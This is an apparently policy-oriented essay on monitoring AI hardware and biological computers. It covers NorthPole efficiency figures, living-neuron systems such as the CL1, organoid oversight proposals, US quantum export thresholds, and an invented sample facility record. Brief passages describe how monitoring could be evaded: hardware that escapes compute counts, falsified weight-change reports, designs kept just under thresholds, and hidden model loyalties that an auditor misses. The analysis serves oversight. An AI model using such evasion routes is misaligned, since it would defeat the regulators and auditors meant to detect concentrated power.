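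The NorthPole results show how much these choices matter for language models. The table's last column gives the number of tokens one megawatt could produce each second.

| System | Model size | Power counted | Joules per token | Tokens per second from 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 1 request | 3 billion | Card only | 1.72 | 0.6 million |
| H100, 16 requests | 3 billion | Card only | 0.21 | 4.8 million |
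| NorthPole, 28 requests | 3 billion | Cards only | 0.024 | 42 million |
| NorthPole rack, 84 requests | 8 billion | Whole servers | 1.0 | 1 million |

NorthPole's figure rises about 40-fold from the third row to the last. The model in the last row is less than three times as large, but that row also counts the servers and fans, which use more power than the cards. The larger model also needs 84 cards instead of 16, and each set of 84 produces about a third as many tokens as the set of 16. Anyone who took the first NorthPole result as typical would greatly overestimate what a data centre full of these chips could do.

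Low energy use does not show whether a system is dangerous, because an efficient chip might run a harmless hearing aid or a large force of military planners. The measure is more useful for estimating capacity. A regulator who knows how much electricity a site uses, and how much energy its chips need per token, can estimate the largest AI workforce the site could run. For that purpose, the rules should specify the model and the number of requests, and should count the power of the whole server.

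### The share of weights that change

For chips that learn during use, Kashif and colleagues propose tracking how much of the model has changed. They write that many neuromorphic chips can set a one-bit flag whenever a connection changes. The chip, or a program that reads it, would then calculate:

weight-change ratio = weights changed during the period ÷ total weights

Suppose a heart monitor has 1 million weights and normally changes 500 of them (0.05%) a day. One night it changes 200,000 (20%). The patient's condition may have changed, the sensor may be faulty, or someone may have tampered with the device. The hospital cannot identify the cause from the percentage alone, but it can use the jump as a signal to check the device, which could stop learning until the check is done.

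Slow changes are harder to catch. If the monitor changed a different 500 weights every day, a tenth of the model would be new after 200 days, yet no daily reading would look unusual. A regulator should therefore also compare the current weights with the approved version. The ratio counts a tiny adjustment to a weight the same as a complete reversal, so changes to a few important weights might go unnoticed. The owner could also falsify the report unless the chip protected its flags. Counting operations securely on a GPU is hard for the same reason. Kashif and colleagues cite NeuroBench for the idea, but the measures of model complexity that Yik and colleagues define there do not include it.

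The ratio would be most useful when it is zero, because an auditor who has searched a model for secret loyalties could then be confident that the same weights are still in use months later. This would work for any chip that could report changes reliably, including an ordinary GPU. But it would not reveal a loyalty that the auditor had missed.

### Scoring a system on thirteen factors

Another response is to rely less on computation. In *Beyond Compute*, Watson (2025) proposes scoring each AI system from 0 to 10 on thirteen factors and adding the weighted scores. Emergent capabilities and autonomy have the largest weights, at 11% each. Training computation counts for 7%, and so do unusual designs and hardware, including light-based chips and living neurons.

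This makes it hard to escape attention by changing hardware. If a regulator could not measure a system's training computation and scored that factor as zero, the total would fall by at most 0.7 points out of 10. But using an unusual chip can add up to 0.7 points even if a GPU could do everything the chip does. It is also unclear whether good alignment with human values raises or lowers the total, because Watson includes both alignment and deceptiveness as factors but does not say that good alignment should lower it.

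The bigger limitation is that someone has to examine a system before scoring it, so Watson's method can only help a regulator decide how closely to watch a system it has already found. Counting chips, by contrast, can alert a regulator to a developer it knew nothing about.

### Chips that compute with light or voltages

Photonic chips calculate with light, and analogue chips use continuously varying quantities such as voltages. Watson warns that photonic chips could make compute thresholds obsolete or difficult to audit, but gives no performance figures. Yik and colleagues included a test of predicting a single changing number in NeuroBench, partly because neuromorphic prototypes combining analogue and digital circuits were still too small to handle large networks. Kashif and colleagues add that neuromorphic chips are made in small runs, that specialised designs are expensive, and that the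 chips are hard to combine with conventional tools.

Analogue chips are hard to measure because NeuroBench's operation counts assume a digital system that works in separate steps. A regulator could instead count the operations that an ordinary chip would need for the same result. If an analogue circuit multiplies 256 inputs by a grid of 256 × 256 weights, it replaces 65,536 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 131,000 digital operations each time it runs. The manufacturer would have to disclose the size of the grid and how often the circuit can run. This method would work less well for a circuit that changes continuously, since it has no separate runs to count.

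## Computers that use living neurons

Biological computers process signals in living cells. The ones closest to practical use combine a silicon chip with neurons grown from human stem cells. Much of the monitoring designed for AI hardware would miss them, because they don't need advanced AI chips and nobody knows how to count their operations. But in 2026 the best-known biological computer still played video games at a beginner's level.

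### From stem cells to a game controller

*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg et al., 2026) describes how researchers at the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe prepare the cells. They use chemicals to turn stem cells, which can become many other types of cell, into neurons. After 30 to 40 days, they freeze the young neurons in liquid nitrogen. To start a new culture, they thaw some, place them on a chip and wait 60 days for them to mature and form connections.

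The chip is a microelectrode array, a surface of tiny electrodes that stimulates neurons and records their activity. Zhou and colleagues used arrays with 60 electrodes. In their main test, a simulated agent searched for food on a grid of six by six squares, and each move had four steps:

1. Software turned the direction of the food into electrical pulses. A slow rate of 4 pulses a second meant that the food was to the left, and a fast rate of 40 or more meant that it was to the right or behind.
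2. The pulses set off spikes in nearby neurons, and the activity spread through the culture.
3. Software counted the spikes in three regions of the chip, which stood for "left", "right" and "forward". The agent made the move whose region had become most active compared with its usual level.
4. The chip delivered regular bursts of pulses after a good move and irregular pulses after a bad one.

Connections between neurons change with activity, so the same input can produce a different response later. The software for the first and third steps stayed the same throughout each test, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

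Researchers first connected cultured neurons to outside tasks in this way in the early 2000s (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, 2026). Since then, mainly the equipment has changed. Programmers can now control the pulses in Python, a common programming language, and Cnews.cz's *Serverový rack dostal živé lidské neurony* reports that the software can respond to the neurons up to 25,000 times a second.

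### Pong and the word "sentience"

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022) connected cultures of mouse and human neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a bouncing ball. The ball's position determined which of eight electrodes delivered pulses, and at what rate. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

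The main experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. The researchers compared the two kinds of neuron with three control groups.

| Group | Sessions | What moved the paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Activity in the culture |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Activity in the culture |
| Chips with liquid but no cells | 80 | Electrical signals from the chip |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42 | Activity in the culture |
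| Computer simulation | 38 | Random noise |

Only the human and mouse neurons that received information about the ball improved. Their average rally was longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then it was also longer than every control group's. Human neurons started out worse than the simulation and the empty chips but ended slightly better than the mouse neurons.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Cultures that received regular pulses after a hit and unpredictable ones after a miss improved over time, while those that received information about the ball but no feedback did not.

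This is good evidence that a culture can adapt to a task within minutes. But the skill was modest, since Kagan and colleagues counted any rally of more than three hits as long. It also did not clearly last between sessions, and the cultures seemed to start learning again each time.

The paper's most disputed claim is that the neurons were "sentient". Kagan and colleagues define the word as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use it to mean able to feel pain or pleasure, an ability the experiment did not measure. Under the paper's definition, a heart monitor that adapts to its patient might also be sentient. *Playing Brains* discusses the word's ethical consequences, which arise because a being that can feel may deserve protection.

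The experiment's results can be explained without assuming that the neurons feel anything. Kagan and colleagues favour a theory in which neurons change their activity to make their input more predictable, but they also suggest that regular pulses may simply strengthen existing connections while irregular ones disrupt them. They describe their evidence for the theory as inconclusive.

### What the Doom demonstration showed

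In early 2026, Cortical Labs showed neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player moves through a maze and shoots monsters. The game ran on an ordinary computer. Software turned what was on the screen into pulses for the neurons, and their spikes into movements and shots.

Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the neurons did better than a system that fired at random but still lost often. According to Lidovky.cz's *Lidské mozkové buňky ve zkumavce se naučily slavnou videohru Doom*, Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, compared them to a beginner who had never seen a computer.

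The demonstration is better evidence of progress in programming than of what the neurons can do. Cortical Labs took more than 18 months to get its original system to play Pong, while Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biological computing, got Doom working in about a week. But the software between the game and the cells could account for much of the performance. To measure the neurons' contribution, someone would have to run the same software with no cells on the chip, as Kagan and colleagues did for Pong. The company also says that the neurons reached this level faster than conventional machine learning, but that claim needs a published comparison to support it.

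### The CL1 and its sites

Cole used the CL1, a self-contained biological computer that Cortical Labs introduced in March 2025. It combines the chip and its neurons with a conventional computer and a life-support system that keeps the cells warm, feeds them and removes waste. The CL1 costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Customers can also pay for remote access.

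The company has 120 units in Melbourne. In August 2026, the company and DayOne, a data-centre operator, presented a rack of 20 at the National University of Singapore, whose Life Sciences Institute grows the neurons. TechSpot reports that the Singapore project could expand in phases to up to 1,000 units.

Sources disagree about how many neurons a unit contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800,000, or 16 million for the rack. TechSpot and Lidovky.cz give about 200,000, which would make 4 million for the rack. Chip.pl's *Żywe neurony zamiast czystego krzemu. Pierwsze poza Australią biologiczne centrum danych* (2026) gives a range of 200,000 to 800,000 per unit.

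The lower figure is better supported. Zhou and colleagues, many of whom work for Cortical Labs, put 200,000 neurons on each chip that had two types of neuron, and apparently 100,000 on each chip that had only one. The higher figure matches the roughly 800,000 mouse cells on each chip in the Pong experiment, and Lidovky.cz attributes it to that earlier prototype. However, neither Cortical Labs nor the university seems to have published a count for the units in Singapore, and those units could hold a different number.

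Power use is less uncertain. Cortical Labs claims that each unit draws about 25 watts. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, with 99% of readings at or below 25.5. *A data centre rack running on living neurons* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figure of 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. Twenty units at 25 watts would draw only 500 watts, so either other equipment in the rack uses the rest or a full rack holds more than 20 units.

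Nearly all of a CL1's power goes to electronics and life support. A human brain uses about 20 watts for some 86 billion neurons. At the same rate, the CL1's 200,000 neurons would need about 0.00005 watts. The machine draws almost half a million times that much. Hon Weng Chong, the company's chief executive, has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which could be true of the cells but not of the machine.

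The neurons live for up to six months, after which the owner has to replace them. Six months is long for the field. Mok reports in *Chips With Neural Tissue Aim to Make AI More Energy Efficient* that a team at Johns Hopkins University had kept its living chips working for up to a month.

### A contest with eight artificial neurons

By August 2026, nobody had published benchmarks comparing the Singapore rack with ordinary servers, according to IO+, but Zhou and colleagues had compared individual CL1 cultures with conventional software on the grid game. They tested 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and rate of the pulses, on 26 cultures for more than 4,000 hours in total. Twelve combinations consistently produced learning.

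The conventional competitor was a small artificial neural network that learned by trial and error. With the same number of moves, the cultures scored 18% more than the network in one long game and 25% more in five short ones. The network needed at least four times as many games to match the cultures.

With the best 1% of settings, the agent's move matched the direction of the food 39% of the time in the first game and 53% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. The controls were stronger than in the Doom demonstration. Chips without cells showed almost no improvement, and the improvement also disappeared, on average, when the researchers assigned the three regions in the same recordings to the wrong moves. Picking the best settings afterwards exaggerates the gain somewhat, and with the best 10% the match rate rose only from 35% to 42%. But the settings also worked on cultures that the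 researchers had not used to find them.

The result is real, but the artificial network was a weak competitor. It had a single hidden layer of eight units, while the cultures in this part of the study had about 100,000 living neurons each. Given 200 times as many games, the network reached about 75% of the maximum score. Zhou and colleagues did not test the cultures with that much practice, although the cultures' scores were still rising.

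A system that learns from few moves can still learn slowly. With the best settings, the biological computer took 6 to 12 seconds for each move and its feedback, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes. At 22.7 watts, it used between 20,000 and 41,000 joules. A network with eight hidden units could practise for four times as many moves in a few seconds. Even if that took ten seconds on a desktop computer drawing 100 watts, it would use only 1,000 joules, less than the biological computer used on this task.

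The cultures' advantage would be more useful for tasks where a computer cannot speed up practice. A robot has to wait for its arm to move, and every failure may damage something, so learning from a quarter as many attempts could save a lot of time and reduce damage. In *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, McRae (2026) reports that Cortical Labs and Honda are also working on controlling a robot dog.

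### Organoids, FinalSpark and Brainoware

Other groups use neural organoids, small three-dimensional tissues that share some features of the brain. McRae describes an experiment in which human organoids about a millimetre wide sorted signals from a sensor that touched Braille characters. The researchers reached their best accuracy, 83%, by combining several organoids.

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, lets researchers experiment on living neurons over the internet. It claims to have stored a "bio bit", a single unit of data, in its cells. According to Mok, the company hopes to offer biological servers for general computing in about a decade that match the performance of digital processors and use far less energy. Its adviser Ewelina Kurtys told Mok that the biggest challenge was working out how to program neurons at all.

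Brainoware, a system that Cai and colleagues described in 2023, avoids part of that problem with a method called reservoir computing. The researchers send signals into an organoid, which turns them into more complex patterns of activity, and train ordinary software, rather than the tissue, to interpret the patterns. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* reports that researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln used this method with a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart, cutting the training time from several days to a few minutes. However, the method makes it harder to tell how much of the skill is in the cells, since the part that learns is software.

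### Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons

A rack of 20 units holds about 4 million neurons by the lower count and 16 million by the higher. The number of racks needed to match a human brain is:

racks = 86 billion ÷ neurons in one rack

| | 200,000 neurons a unit | 800,000 neurons a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a rack | 4 million | 16 million |
| Racks to match one brain | 21,500 | 5,375 |
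| Units | 430,000 | 107,500 |
| Cost at $35,000 a unit | $15 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Power, from 25 W a unit to 1,000 W a rack | 11 to 22 megawatts | 2.7 to 5.4 megawatts |
| New cultures needed each day | About 2,400 | About 590 |

The last row assumes that every culture survives for six months. Even with 1,000 units, the Singapore site would have less than 1% of a brain's neurons by either count.

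A system of this size would still not be a brain, because much of what a brain can do depends on how its neurons connect. Kagan and colleagues point out that a flat layer of cells has far fewer possible connections than the three-dimensional brain of even a small animal. Neurons in different units also have no direct connection, so all signals between them must pass through electrodes and software. With 60 electrodes for 200,000 neurons, there is one electrode for about every 3,300 cells.

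IO+ compares the rack's supposed 16 million neurons to the number in a frog's brain, but the number of neurons doesn't show how capable a system is. A frog can find food, escape from predators and mate, while the neurons in a CL1 perform poorly at an old computer game. In the contest with the artificial network, eight artificial units came fairly close to matching the performance of 100,000 living neurons.

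Converting neurons into FLOP does not help either. Schottlender and colleagues put the brain at around 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ten times the top of the range Forethought used for its AI workforce. Dividing that figure equally among the brain's neurons would give a CL1 about 2.3 trillion operations per second, roughly 0.2% of what an H100 can do. Using the bottom of Forethought's range, 10¹³, would give it only 23 million operations per second. The two results differ by a factor of 100,000, and neither measures what the machine can do. Zhou and colleagues reject such comparisons because neurons don't do arithmetic and compute in ways that scientists don't fully understand.

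A regulator who wanted to compare biological computers with chips would have to test them on the same tasks, as NeuroBench does for brain-inspired chips.

### Can anyone copy trained tissue?

None of this research is about political power, so its implications for control have to be inferred. The most important one concerns copying. The AI workforce Forethought describes would consist of copies of a trained model, but a trained culture of living neurons can't currently be copied. What it has learned is stored in connections among many thousands of cells, and nobody has shown how to read all those connections and recreate them in another dish.

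The learning may also fade too quickly to be of much use. *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*, by Jacobs, describes an experiment at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which mouse organoids learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. With feedback based on their past performance, they reached a good level of control in 46% of training cycles, more than ten times the rate with random feedback or none. The improvement disappeared after about 45 minutes without activity.

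There are some signs that skills could last longer. Yeni Akit reports an unpublished result from the Nebraska group, in which a CL1 could still play Mario Kart after learning other tasks. If other laboratories confirm this, it would remove one obstacle, but the culture would still die within months, and the skill would be lost.

Other parts of the system are easy to copy. A company can freeze large numbers of untrained neurons and thaw them later. It can also reuse the settings that Zhou and colleagues found, which worked on new cultures. If good settings let every culture learn a valuable skill in minutes, copying the finished network would matter much less, though the owner would still have to grow and train each culture separately. Even if one CL1 could do one person's job, which is a very generous assumption, a workforce of five million, the lowest of Forethought's estimates, would need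 ten million new cultures a year.

Because of that work, a ruler would still need some of the people whom AI might otherwise replace. In three of the four groups of cultures that Zhou and colleagues tested, someone changed the cells' liquid by hand every day. A ruler's technicians could refuse to come to work, and the computers might stop working within days. This protection would end if machines fed the cells instead, as a pump did for the other group.

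### Would anyone notice a capable version?

Low power use is the main reason to worry that these computers would escape detection. At the rates Cortical Labs gives for a rack, 1,000 units would draw 40 to 50 kilowatts, about as much as four or five servers with eight H100s each. They would fit in an ordinary building, where a satellite survey of large data centres would not find them, and a register of AI chips would not list them. Laboratories that study disease also use the supplies these units need, such as stem cells, nutrients and electrode arrays, so unusual orders would be harder to recognise.

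But a site with as many neurons as one human brain would draw 11 to 22 megawatts, using the lower neuron count. That is about as much as 8,000 to 17,000 H100s with their servers, so the site would be no easier to hide than a large AI data centre. To stay secret, a biological computer would have to be useful with far fewer neurons than a brain, or need far less equipment per neuron.

For now, the easiest way to monitor these machines is to ask Cortical Labs, the company that sells them. According to Yeni Akit, Cortical Labs says that about 40 laboratories, companies and individuals own a CL1 or pay for remote access, and that 4,000 people are on a waiting list. The company's records would not include research groups that build their own systems, and they would become less complete if competitors entered the market.

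Several results would make biological computing a present concern for people who worry about concentrated power.

| Result | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Living neurons do valuable work better than a cheap chip, counting time and energy | A small advantage over eight artificial units in a simple game, counting only the number of moves |
| Performance keeps rising as researchers add neurons or connect cultures | Better Braille recognition from several organoids together, but no published test of a whole CL1 rack |
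| Skills last for months | Loss after 45 minutes in one experiment, and an unpublished claim of longer memory |
| Researchers can transfer a skill to a new culture | Transfer of the settings, but not of what a culture has learned |
| Each neuron needs much less supporting equipment | About 25 watts for every 200,000 neurons |

The first two matter most. If a rack of living neurons could write working software or plan a supply route as well as a small language model, and adding a second rack clearly improved its performance, governments would have good reason to start registering these machines. Longer memory alone would not justify registration, because a culture could remember how to play Mario Kart for six months without being able to do anything more useful.

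## Two attempts to oversee an immature technology

A government that waits for proof that living neurons can do valuable work may register the machines too late, but if it acts sooner, it has to guess what to measure. This choice has already come up in two other fields. Researchers who grow neural organoids have proposed an international system to monitor their own work, and the United States has restricted exports of quantum computers, including some that may be too weak for practical use.

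### Hundreds of laboratories and no central record

In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid and assembloid research*, Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues (2025) called for a permanent international process to monitor and guide the field. The process would collect information about the research, encourage discussion among scientists and the public, and offer guidance when needed. It would also cover assembloids, which are organoids joined so that signals pass between them, and the transplantation of human tissue into animals.

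The following week, more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and others met at Asilomar in California, according to Stanford University's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*. Scientists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Stanford University published the new meeting's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, in September 2026. It does not attribute statements to named participants, so readers cannot tell which proposals came from people who would have to follow them.

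Participants thought existing oversight was too narrow or too slow. University ethics committees review one project at a time, and only when a researcher submits it. Organoids also don't fit neatly into the American system, which has separate committees for research on people and on animals. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the call for monitoring, points out in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025) that organoids are neither people nor animals.

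Guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research apply more widely, but the society has substantially revised them only three times in 18 years. In the 2021 version, the society asks researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, no matter how complex the tissue is. Insoo Hyun, who helped write that version, says in WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that his group had "a let's wait and see attitude". The US National Academies published a thorough report the same year, but they write reports only when someone pays for them, and may never write another on organoids.

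As a result, nobody has an overview. One working group at Asilomar admitted, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done." The participants proposed that an international system should do five things:

1. Follow publications, conferences and funding to spot new abilities early.
2. Bring scientists, ethicists, patients, officials and others together regularly.
3. Write practical guidance, including thresholds for closer scrutiny.
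4. Advise and train local ethics committees.
5. Study public attitudes and explain the research.

The first of these is closest to counting chips, but it relies on what researchers publish or choose to disclose. The participants wanted "situational awareness" and said explicitly that they did not want surveillance.

### What the organoid researchers worry about

The participants worried mainly that organoids might become sentient, that donors might not understand what scientists may do with their cells, that animals might suffer when they receive human tissue, and that someone might misuse the research. Stanford University (2026) gives the examples of testing biological weapons and selling unproven "organoid therapy" to desperate patients. Concentration of power was not among the main worries.

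When participants discussed computing with living tissue, they focused mostly on donors and the tissue itself. A donor who is happy to help cure a disease might object to their tissue becoming part of a computer. If organoids connected to AI became sophisticated enough, people might also owe them some moral consideration. Participants considered these questions largely theoretical for now.

They had fairly good reasons to think that current organoids cannot feel. An organoid can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, but it lacks the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that scientists think mammals need for consciousness. It also has no senses and no way to act on the world unless researchers transplant it.

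That last reason is weaker for living-neuron computers, which are designed to receive signals and act on them. The cultures that played Pong had an input, an output and feedback on their mistakes. This is not evidence that they felt anything, because electrical pulses are a poor substitute for eyes and hands, and the cultures were flat layers of cells without a brain's structure. But the argument that organoids aren't sentient because they are cut off from the world needs to be reconsidered once a company connects them to a game.

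### Review triggers without numbers

Participants suggested defining "review triggers", meaning combinations of size, complexity and function that would require an ethical review instead of a simple report. They also suggested comparing organoids with animals whose abilities are better understood, and tracking signs such as sustained rhythmic activity or responses to stimuli.

Combining criteria is sensible because a threshold based on size alone is easy to get around. If a rule required review above 3 million neurons, a laboratory could grow four organoids of 2 million each without review, then join them into an assembloid of 8 million. A rule that also considered function might cover a small culture that plays a video game and exempt a larger, unconnected organoid.

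The participants did not propose numbers for the thresholds. They left the underlying theory to academic work that would continue while guidelines were drafted. This is understandable, since scientists do not agree on what consciousness is or how to detect it, but a committee could not apply the triggers as they stand.

They also left open whether a new or existing organisation should run the system, whom it would answer to, how often it would meet and who would pay. Most working groups preferred advice to binding rules. Journals could refuse papers that lacked proof of an ethics review, and funders could attach conditions to grants. Public money pays for most of this research, so such pressure might work well at universities.

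The conference report recommends an initial two to three years to produce draft guidelines, a monitoring system and a design for a lasting organisation. If that work began when the report came out, it would finish between late 2028 and late 2029, seven or eight years after the last guidelines, in a field where, as one researcher told Zimmer (2025), "Every month, you don't know what is coming."

### Whether the proposals reach a commercial data centre

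Cortical Labs, which rents out living neurons, could fall outside most of this system. The report defines organoids as three-dimensional tissues that organise themselves, but the cells in the company's machines grow in a flat layer on a chip. A narrow reading of the definition would therefore exclude the best-known biological computer.

Even if the definition were wider, journals and funders would have little influence over a company that earns its money from customers, because it needs no grants and can keep its results private. Cortical Labs has some contact with academic oversight because it publishes research and a university institute grows the neurons for the Singapore rack, but a private customer who rents units to develop a product might have none. The report says little about such companies, although it recommends bringing more people from industry into the discussion.

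International rules on neurotechnology might not fill the gap either. On 5 November 2025, UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures, "encompassing both hardware and software", that directly measure, analyse or modulate the nervous system to understand or influence it.

Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* concludes that this definition probably excludes organoids, but that regulators could interpret it either way. If the definition covers only hardware and software, living tissue falls outside it, but if those are just examples, an organoid might count as a system for understanding the nervous system. UNESCO's own examples are mostly devices, though it says the list is incomplete.

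A living-neuron computer fits the definition even less well when a customer uses it for computing. Its electrodes measure and stimulate neurons, but those neurons are not part of anyone's nervous system, and the customer may have no interest in how the brain works. Stanford Law School tentatively recommends that lawmakers exclude organoids for now and keep the neurotechnology rules in reserve. That would avoid applying rules for headsets and implants to tissue in a dish, but it would leave commercial sites without specific international guidance.

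### The American rule for quantum computers

The United States took almost the opposite approach to quantum computers. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both until someone measures them. This could make some calculations much faster, but qubits are fragile and operations on them often go wrong.

The US Commerce Department rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) took effect on 6 September 2024. It requires a licence to export a quantum computer with enough working qubits and a low enough error rate. The error rate is the average for the controlled-NOT, an operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of its neighbour.

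| Working qubits | The rule applies if the error rate is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

It may seem odd that the limit is strictest about quality for the smallest machines. If errors are independent and the machine does not correct them, the chance of completing a calculation without one is:

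chance = (1 − error rate)^(number of operations)

The rule covers machines that differ widely in reliability. One with 50 qubits and an error rate of 0.01% would complete 1,000 operations without a mistake about 90% of the time, while one with 1,500 qubits and an error rate of 0.6% would do so about once in 400 attempts.

The larger machine is covered because it can use some of its qubits to correct errors. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one much more reliable "logical" qubit. If this took 100 physical qubits, the larger machine could have 15 logical qubits and the smaller one none. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore treats a small machine as advanced only if its qubits are very reliable, but sets a looser standard for large machines.

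The steps also create sharp boundaries. Under this scale, a machine with 99 qubits and an error rate of 0.05% needs no licence, but one with 100 qubits and the same error rate does. A manufacturer could design a machine just below a step, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. The scale also leaves out quantum annealers, a different type of machine.

The rule also covers certain chips that work near absolute zero, powerful cooling systems, and purified silicon and germanium. This makes it harder to get around, because a country that could not buy a complete machine would also struggle to buy these parts from American suppliers. Living-neuron computers have no comparable list of specialised parts.

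In principle, exporters need a licence for every destination, but exports to countries with equivalent controls are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security will normally refuse licences for a group of countries that includes China and Russia.

The rule has changed little since it took effect. It is an "interim final" rule, meaning it applied while the government was still collecting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected some errors in December 2024, but none in the entry for quantum computers. FR Tracker (2024), an unofficial index, lists no other document in the process, and Base's *ECCN 4A906*, an unofficial copy of the entry, has the same eight steps. eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*, part of the official online code, still contained a related reporting duty after amendments up to 11 June 2026. The scale was therefore probably still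 in force then, though an unofficial copy can be out of date.

### Why 34 qubits?

Governments had begun restricting quantum computers before the American rule appeared. The Tom's Hardware article *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reported that France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada had adopted identical limits without publicly explaining them. Britain cited national security and would not elaborate.

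In *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (July 2024), the German research network DFN found no valid official reason for the limits chosen and pointed out that they covered machines too weak for practical use. It guessed that governments feared what current hardware might lead to. Nguyen (2025) similarly argues that beliefs about the power of quantum technology explain the controls better than any technical fact about 2,000 qubits.

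Some simple arithmetic supports the critics at the bottom of the scale. To simulate a quantum computer exactly, an ordinary computer can store one number for every possible combination of qubit values:

memory = 2^(number of qubits) × 16 bytes

Simulating 34 qubits on an ordinary computer takes about 275 gigabytes of memory, which fits in a single large server. An ordinary computer could therefore produce nearly all the results that a perfect 34-qubit machine could. But each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so 50 qubits would take about 18 million gigabytes. The lowest step makes more sense as a limit on technology that could soon lead to something useful than on a machine that is already dangerous.

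The Bureau of Industry and Security gave roughly that explanation in September, just over five weeks after DFN's criticism. It said the number of qubits reflects progress in engineering, the error rate reflects quality, and the two together are a better guide to future progress than either alone. It expected machines with 34 or more good qubits in the near term. This reasonably defends the scale's shape, but it does not explain why the scale begins at 34 instead of 30 or 40.

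A French embassy spokesperson attributed the identical wording to "multilateral negotiations", according to PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*. It makes sense for the limits to match, because a buyer refused by one country could otherwise go to another, but coordination does not justify keeping the reasoning secret. Scientists who do not know why a limit exists cannot tell the government when it has become outdated.

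The controls may also have unwanted effects. RUSI, a British defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that the controls pushed Chinese laboratories and start-ups to work with domestic suppliers, which sped up the growth of a separate Chinese industry. Strong state support had already laid the basis for that industry, so the controls were not the only cause. Even so, controls will eventually stop working if they lead other countries to do without American parts.

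### A broad view or a firm limit

Under the organoid proposal, observers would follow a whole field, including research that no law restricts, but they could not make anyone respond. The quantum rule lets the government stop a sale, but the government learns little from it about machines that nobody exports. An American company could build a 5,000-qubit computer in Chicago and use it only there without needing a licence under this rule. If the concern is concentrated power, a computer that its owner keeps could matter more than one sold abroad.

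The rule does require one kind of monitoring, which covers some foreign employees. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export, even inside the United States. More than half of American degrees related to quantum information science go to temporary residents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security feared that requiring licences for staff from certain countries would be "devastating" to the field. It instead gave these employees general permission and required employers to report on them every year. *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024) lists this disclosure among the rule's main requirements. If a report raises a security concern, the government can require a licence for that person.

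This arrangement is a better model for living-neuron computers than the organoid proposal or the limits on qubits. It gives officials information without stopping everyone's work, and lets them intervene in particular cases. But it singles people out by nationality, which would be a poor way to find out who controls a facility.

Performance limits are harder to copy because they depend on knowing what to measure. Physicists can count qubits and test their error rates, and both affect what the machine can do. Researchers can also count the neurons in a culture, but the count is a poor guide to what the culture can do, so a limit based on it would probably restrict the wrong machines.

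The two cases also differ in timing. The US government began reviewing quantum technology for possible export controls in 2018 and issued its rule in 2024. That was slow, but quantum computers improved slowly enough that they were still not widely useful when the rule was issued. Tools to assess their performance are still being developed. KPMG (2026) reports that a presidential order gave officials 180 days to set up a national centre for this work. For living neurons, it would be better to develop the test before issuing a rule.

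### A sample record for a living-neuron facility

The record below is the author's own worked example. The company, Harbour Biocomputing, and all its figures are invented. The record combines the broad view of the organoid proposal with a measured result like those in the quantum rule.

| Entry | Sample record | Cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Harbour Biocomputing, with an investment fund holding 60% | A few hours, if company records are accurate | People who control the fund through other companies |
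| Customers | Nine universities, four drug companies and one defence contractor that rents 300 of the 400 units | Little for the company, which already bills them, but the list needs protection | Customers acting for someone else |
| Units | 400, each with 200,000 neurons | An annual inspection lasting perhaps two days | Units at other sites, and how capable the cells are |
| Tasks | Drug testing, research on learning, and undisclosed work for the contractor | Staff time, and disputes about trade secrets | Work that customers describe falsely |
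| Performance | 41 points out of 100 on a standard test | Some machine time and an independent tester | Skills that the test does not measure |
| Review trigger | Not reached | Research to choose a sensible threshold | Dangerous uses that need only a weak system |

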